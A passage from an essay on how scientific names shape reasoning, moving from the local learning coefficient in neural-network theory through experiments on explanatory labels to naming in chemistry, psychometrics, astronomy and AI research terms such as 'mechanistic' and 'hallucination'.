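Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with different settings and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all went with lower estimates and better accuracy on new images. We would expect this if gradient descent, like Bayesian learning, benefits from a low λ. But we would also expect much the same pattern under the sensitivity interpretation, because researchers have long suspected that these settings lead to flatter minima. Lau and colleagues say that the theory is rigorous only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it also applies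 to gradient descent, and Hoogland and colleagues call the connection an analogy.

The word "complexity" adds a further claim. *You’re Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* presents the local learning coefficient as "arguably the correct measure of model complexity". Joar Skalse objected in 2023 that a preference for low λ cannot explain why networks learn simple functions, because "simple" would then just mean whatever the model prefers. Lau and colleagues accept this and give an example of their own. A model with one parameter w between 0 and 1 computes

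f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

where f₁ returns its input unchanged and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0, where the model computes the table, the loss grows as w¹⁶ and λ is 1/16. Near w = 1, where it computes the far simpler f₁, the loss grows as the square of the distance and λ is 1/2. The lookup table counts as less complex because this model can implement it with less precision.

They find the example contrived and think λ may track simplicity more generally in real networks. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) takes one approach to this empirical question by relating the estimate to how far a network can be compressed. *Patterning* (2026) builds on the theory directly and describes λ as determining which of several equally accurate algorithms "the posterior favors". This is correct for a Bayesian posterior, but a reader could easily take it as a statement about ordinary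 training.

### Separate names for the estimate and the limit

Cai's remedy is to give different names to quantities that researchers usually run together:

- The *finite-path* quantity is t² times the variance of the noise-free losses at the points the sampler actually visited. The corrected estimator is unbiased for this quantity, whether or not the sampler has converged.
- The *finite-scale* quantity is what an ideal sampler would return after an unlimited run with the same temperature and tether.
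- λ itself is the limit of the finite-scale quantity as t grows. This holds only if the checkpoint is a proper minimum, the samples stay in the intended region and the theory's other assumptions hold.

The toy loss u²v² shows why it is useful to distinguish λ from the finite-scale value. Its λ is 0.5, but with Cai's settings the finite-scale value is about 0.425. A sampler that returned 0.425 would be working correctly, but someone guided only by the name "learning coefficient" would compare that result with 0.5 and record a 15 per cent error. They might then adjust the sampler until it gave the wrong answer for those settings.

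Lau and colleagues mention that another group had already proposed a separate name, "learning capacity", in 2023 for what is in effect a finite-data version of the coefficient. They also mark the estimate in their own formulas with a hat on λ. Like Hubble's "apparent", the hat is easy to leave out of a sentence, and when Lau and colleagues describe their image-classifier results, they write that the "LLC decreases" and the network gets "simpler".

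Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with known values in the paper that introduced the estimator, so the name did not delay the most obvious test. The estimator's behaviour away from minima got less attention. Cai's linear example appeared almost three years later, although it requires only completing a square. Singular learning theory can explain much of this delay, because it is about minima and gives its users little reason to analyse a slope. The name may have contributed by making the output sound like a property of the network at any stage of training. Convenience probably mattered too, since a curve that marks stages of training is useful before anyone knows exactly what it measures.

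Cai's experiments cover only one small type of network, and even with the names, it is still difficult in practice to show that a sampler has converged. But the names help a researcher see what evidence each claim needs. Repeated evaluations on fresh batches support a claim about the path, longer runs and smaller steps support one about the finite scale, and a claim about λ also requires a minimum and lower temperatures. Cai still uses "Local Learning Coefficient" in the title, but follows it with "Probes".

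## Do names change reasoning, and do neutral names help?

Psychologists test the effect of a name with no theory behind it by giving two groups of people the same explanation and including the name in only one version. They have found that a name can make a poor explanation more satisfying, at least to people outside the field. Nobody seems to have tested whether it also changes what researchers decide to investigate.

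### Explanations with a name in them

Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, invented a disorder called "depathapy". In one of their four stories, Randy takes an expensive painting from his office after a colleague jokingly tells him to. Some participants read that he did it because he has depathapy, a tendency to imitate people and obey commands, while others read the same sentence without the name. The 160 American adults, recruited online, each read one story and rated the explanation from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.40 with the name and 3.40 without it, and the name accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation.

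To find out what the name added, Giffin and colleagues ran two more experiments of the same size. In one, both versions called Randy's tendency a "condition", and the name still helped (4.39 against 3.58). In the other, both versions said the condition *causes* the tendency, and the name no longer made a significant difference. The paper's table gives averages of 4.08 and 3.74 for this experiment, which would mean the advantage shrank but didn't vanish. However, the 3.74 is probably a misprint, because the paper's statistical tests fit an average of about 4.3. Giffin and colleagues conclude that people take a name as a sign that the behaviour has an underlying cause.

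A Russian replication with 314 participants, *The Explanatory Effect of a Label* (2022), found a smaller effect, which accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation. It also challenged Giffin's interpretation, because people who saw the name were no more likely to believe in a common cause. The replication proposes instead that the name leads people to classify the behaviour as an illness and then apply what they know about illnesses. In a second experiment, 133 students answered the questions a week after reading the story. Those who had seen "depathapy" tended to forget the word, but they blamed the person less and thought others with the disorder would behave the same way. The name no longer had a detectable effect on how satisfying they found the explanation.

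In *Explaining without Information* (2018), Babak Hemmatian and Steven Sloman studied a different property of names, whether a community already uses them. In four experiments, people rated explanations lower if the label was not in common use, even when the label merely renamed the thing to be explained. In the last two, most participants could not report that common use had affected their ratings. Hemmatian and Sloman think people rely on common use because a widely used word usually does refer to something the community knows. In *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities*, Molnar and Sloman found a similar preference among American partisans for labels that a political community uses.

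The effect extends to medical diagnoses. *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?* (Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman, 2020) describes a psychiatrist who asks why a patient has unfounded worries about parasites, and a colleague who answers, "Because he has perreptophobia." Laypeople found the name more explanatory when mental health experts already used it than when the two colleagues had just made it up, even though nothing else was known about the condition in either case.

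In another experiment, with 360 people, some participants read that a condition's symptoms occurred together by chance and had no common cause. They acknowledged this, but were still more inclined to believe in a common cause when the condition had an established name. This result is more relevant to science than the satisfaction ratings, because a common cause is a hypothesis that a researcher might investigate.

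### From lay readers to experts

Hemmatian and colleagues also tested mental health professionals, probably 132, judging by the study's total. The professionals gave all the uninformative explanations low ratings but still slightly preferred the established labels. The evidence is weak, because a difference this large would occur about 4 per cent of the time if there were no real preference. Their preference, unlike that of laypeople, also disappeared when the order of the questions made the comparison obvious. Experts may therefore be swayed by a familiar name but resist it once they notice the comparison.

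Giffin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar result. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues found that adding irrelevant neuroscience to circular explanations of behaviour made them more satisfying to novices but not to experts.

Aslanov and Guerra (2023), in *Tautological formal explanations*, tried to measure the effect of knowledge directly. They asked 50 Chilean and 51 Russian students to rate statements such as "alcohol promotes cancer because it is a carcinogen". The statement is circular, because a carcinogen is by definition something that promotes cancer. Students still rated it higher than the same statement with the definition written out, by 0.9 points in Chile and 1.9 in Russia. Knowing the definition made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence of no effect, because the experiments had only about a 10 per cent chance of detecting such a difference.

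In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. Adding technical terms to a circular explanation raised its satisfaction rating from about 2.8 to 3.5, and invented terms such as "dryholysis" also worked. Adding them to a complete explanation did not help. They found that people notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the jargon fills it. The effect shrank when participants had to answer a follow-up question or write their own explanation, and this may be a better guide to researchers than the effect itself.

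Researchers do both all the time, so names should mislead them less than they mislead a person reading one paragraph online. But jargon helped only when the explanation was poor, and complete explanations are rare in a young field. Researchers also use many terms from neighbouring specialities without ever having to explain them.

None of these experiments asked participants what they would test next. To test whether names steer research, one could give two groups of researchers the same results, call the selected part of a network a "circuit" for one group and a "sufficient set of edges" for the other, and compare the experiments each group proposes.

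### Jingle, jangle and "mechanistic"

Names could also make it harder for researchers across a field to find and compare each other's work. Psychologists have terms for two such mistakes. The jingle fallacy, which Edward Thorndike described in 1904, is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. The jangle fallacy, which Truman Kelley added in 1927, is assuming that two things differ because their names do. The word "feature" could lead to the jingle fallacy because it can mean a property of a text or a unit of an autoencoder. "Grit" is a well-known candidate for the jangle fallacy. In 2017 Marcus Credé and colleagues combined many studies and found a correlation of 0.84, after correcting for measurement error, between grit and conscientiousness, a trait psychologists had named much earlier.

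In 2025 Dirk Wulff and Rui Mata used language models to look for both fallacies among psychological scales. A language model can turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They computed embeddings for thousands of questionnaire items, for the scales, and for the names of the traits the scales are meant to measure. Scales with similar items but different names may be examples of jangle, and scales with the same name but dissimilar items may be examples of jingle. The embeddings also helped to predict how strongly people's scores on different scales correlate, so the method captures more than shared vocabulary.

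This method makes it practical to search hundreds of scales for redundant names. Similar wording doesn't prove that two scales measure the same thing, so someone still has to check each possible duplicate against data from people. The method also can't show whether a new name caused the duplication or whether a researcher who wanted a new scale gave it a new name.

The same difficulty arises with the word "mechanistic" in research on neural networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability":

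1. Research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network.
2. Any research that describes a network's internals.
3. Work by a particular community, which grew out of research at OpenAI and Anthropic and out of concern about the risks of AI.
4. All research on interpretability.

Chris Olah introduced the term in 2020, while studying image classifiers, to distinguish his work from saliency methods. Those methods highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer. The distinction made sense for images, but when Olah's colleagues and followers moved to language models, they entered a field where researchers had been analysing neurons, attention and internal representations since about 2016. The newcomers mostly published on blogs and forums, and many established researchers didn't know about them.

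Saphra and Wiegreffe describe much duplicated work. Popular guides for newcomers begin their history of the field in 2021 or 2022. One guide credits a 2022 paper with activation patching, a technique that swaps internal values between two runs of a network, though others had applied it to neural networks in 2020. The same guide counts the technique, but not that paper, as mechanistic. Around 2018, researchers also found that some probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Heap and colleagues reported a similar problem for sparse autoencoders in 2025.

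The word "mechanistic" probably did less to cause this duplication than the separate forums and training programmes. Much of Saphra and Wiegreffe's direct evidence consists of public complaints by established researchers, who had reason to feel overlooked, and it can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the social divide. Many established researchers later began to call their own work mechanistic, partly because funding and students were going to work with that name. If the difference in names had been the main obstacle, sharing a name should have largely removed the division, but Saphra and Wiegreffe think the shared name only hides it.

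### Faraday's electrodes

Michael Faraday replaced a theory-laden name in 1834. An electric current can split a dissolved compound, and its parts collect at the two pieces of metal that carry the current into and out of the solution. Chemists called these pieces of metal "poles", as in a magnet, and many thought the poles attracted the parts of the compound. Faraday had already found that a compound could decompose when the current reached it through air, with no metal touching the solution. He concluded that the forces responsible were inside the solution, so he wanted a word that indicated only where the current passed. He chose "electrode", from the Greek for "way". William Whewell, a scholar at Cambridge, suggested the related terms "anode", "cathode" and "ion".

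The decisive experiments came before the new words, so the words didn't prompt them. Like Hubble's "apparent" velocities, "electrode" reflected a doubt that Faraday already had. The term may still have helped later readers learn about electrolysis without also learning the theory of attraction.

"Ion" is an example of a fairly neutral name that came to imply a theory. It comes from the Greek for "going", and Faraday used it for whatever travelled to an electrode. In the 1880s Svante Arrhenius argued that salts split into charged particles as soon as they dissolve, even without a current, and "ion" came to mean such a particle. Chemists now also use the word for the charged particles in a crystal of table salt, which stay in place. The change in meaning does no harm because the evidence for charged particles is very good and everyone learns the modern definition.

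Whewell later gave a rule in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* (1840) that terms implying a theory are admissible as far as the theory has been proved. By this standard, chemists should have given up "pole", but astronomers may speak of a nearby galaxy's recession velocity today. The rule is sensible for established sciences but less useful in a young field, where researchers need names before anyone has proved a theory, and where supporters and critics will disagree about how much has been proved.

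### A letter and a plot

An even more neutral choice is a single letter. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that every test depends partly on a general factor, later called g, and partly on something specific to that test. If a₁ is how strongly test 1 depends on g, and a₂ is the same for test 2, then the correlation between the two tests is

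r₁₂ = a₁ × a₂

For any four tests, r₁₂ × r₃₄ then equals r₁₃ × r₂₄, because both products equal a₁a₂a₃a₄. If a₁ to a₄ are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, then 0.72 × 0.42 and 0.63 × 0.48 both equal 0.3024. Spearman could check this pattern without knowing what g was.

Yet in *The Abilities of Man* (1927), Spearman argued that g might be a kind of mental energy that drives many specialised "engines" in the brain. He added this interpretation despite having used a letter as the name. The pattern in the correlations doesn't support it over the alternatives. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern can appear without any general factor, if each test draws on a different sample of many small, independent abilities. MacCorquodale and Meehl later made the same point about gases. An advantage of the letter is that psychologists who reject mental energy can still use it for the statistical factor.

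Astronomers made a similar change of name for a pattern in the rotation of galaxies. Stars and gas in the outer parts of many galaxies orbit faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. In 2004 Stacy McGaugh described a "mass discrepancy–acceleration relation", in which the gap between the mass that the motion requires and the mass astronomers can see grows as the acceleration falls. In 2016 McGaugh, Federico Lelli and James Schombert published a new version, which they called the "radial acceleration relation". At 2,693 points in 153 galaxies, they compared the observed acceleration with the acceleration expected from visible matter and found

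g_obs = g_bar / (1 − e^(−√(g_bar/g†)))

Here g_obs is the observed acceleration, g_bar is the expected one, and g† is a constant of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s². When g_bar is 100 times g†, the two accelerations are almost equal. When g_bar is a hundredth of g†, the observed acceleration is about 10.5 times the expected one.

"Mass discrepancy" suggests that the problem lies in the amount of mass, as it does if galaxies contain dark matter. "Radial acceleration" also suits astronomers who think the laws of motion or gravity need changing. McGaugh and colleagues allowed for both possibilities, but they may have dropped the older name for a reason other than neutrality, because they also changed what they plotted. The mass discrepancy is a ratio calculated partly from the visible matter, so an error in estimating visible matter can affect both axes of the older plot. Each axis of the new plot comes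 from a separate kind of measurement, and the new name describes those axes.

Mordehai Milgrom proposed modified laws of motion, the main alternative to dark matter, in 1983, when astronomers commonly spoke of "missing mass", so the older vocabulary didn't prevent that idea either. His theory predicts a relation like the one now called the "radial acceleration relation". Supporters of dark matter and of modified dynamics both use that name but still disagree about what explains the relation.

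### The case for theory-laden names

A name that implies a theory can suggest how to test that theory, as "anxiety proneness" and "heat capacity" did. Faraday's "electrode" is a safer name than "pole", but it doesn't suggest an experiment, whereas "pole" suggests removing the poles to see what happens.

Suggestive names are also easier to learn. *Conceptual Engineering Should be Empirical* argues that an informative label, such as "sexual harassment", helps a new concept spread by combining ideas people already have, while a misleading label hinders it. The same label can inform one person and mislead another, so the article recommends testing labels on their intended users. Technical fields rarely do this. Such tests could show whether new students take "circuit" to mean that a network has only one circuit for each task. A neutral label like McDermott's G0034 would pass a test for false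 implications, but a program with hundreds of such labels would be almost impossible to discuss.

Familiar words also link results from different fields, as "circuit" links neural networks with neuroscience. Such links can be wrong, but researchers can check them, whereas a purely procedural name suggests no link to check. A neutral name can also hide disagreement. Two psychologists can both report a correlation with g when one takes g to be mental energy and the other a statistical summary, and a reader may not notice the difference.

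*Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field judges rigour mainly by whether people apply mathematical and statistical methods correctly, and calls for five other kinds as well. One of these, conceptual rigour, requires researchers to make clear which concept they are studying, define it specifically enough for their work, and choose terms that don't carry misleading meanings. The paper calls this last requirement terminological rigour.

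Their main example is "hallucination". Researchers have used it for nonsensical output, factual errors, content that isn't in the input, and content that isn't in the training data. Suppose a model's correct answer to a question about a document includes a true fact that isn't in the document. This is a hallucination if the word means content that isn't in the input, but not if it means a factual error, so two teams could report different hallucination rates for the same answers. The word normally refers to a perceptual experience, which Olteanu and colleagues consider incompatible with AI systems.

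Definitions would solve the first problem without a new name. A team that reports "the share of claims not supported by the document" has said what it measured, whatever it calls that share. The second problem is harder to judge, because Olteanu and colleagues offer examples and arguments but no evidence that a different word would have led researchers to run different tests. The experiments on labels partly support their worry about readers, especially those outside the field.

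Their proposal allows theory-laden names whose connotations don't mislead. "Anxiety proneness" could be acceptable if the tester stated what it meant and what evidence would count against it. LeDoux's proposal to reserve "fear" for feelings is a harder case, because a rule about terminology can't settle it ahead of the evidence about the brain.

Olteanu and colleagues also use a word's connotations themselves. They note that AI researchers treat rigour as a virtue but often regard questions about the social effects of their work as somebody else's job. They extend the name "rigor" to cover background assumptions, values and definitions, hoping to persuade those researchers that such questions are part of their job too.
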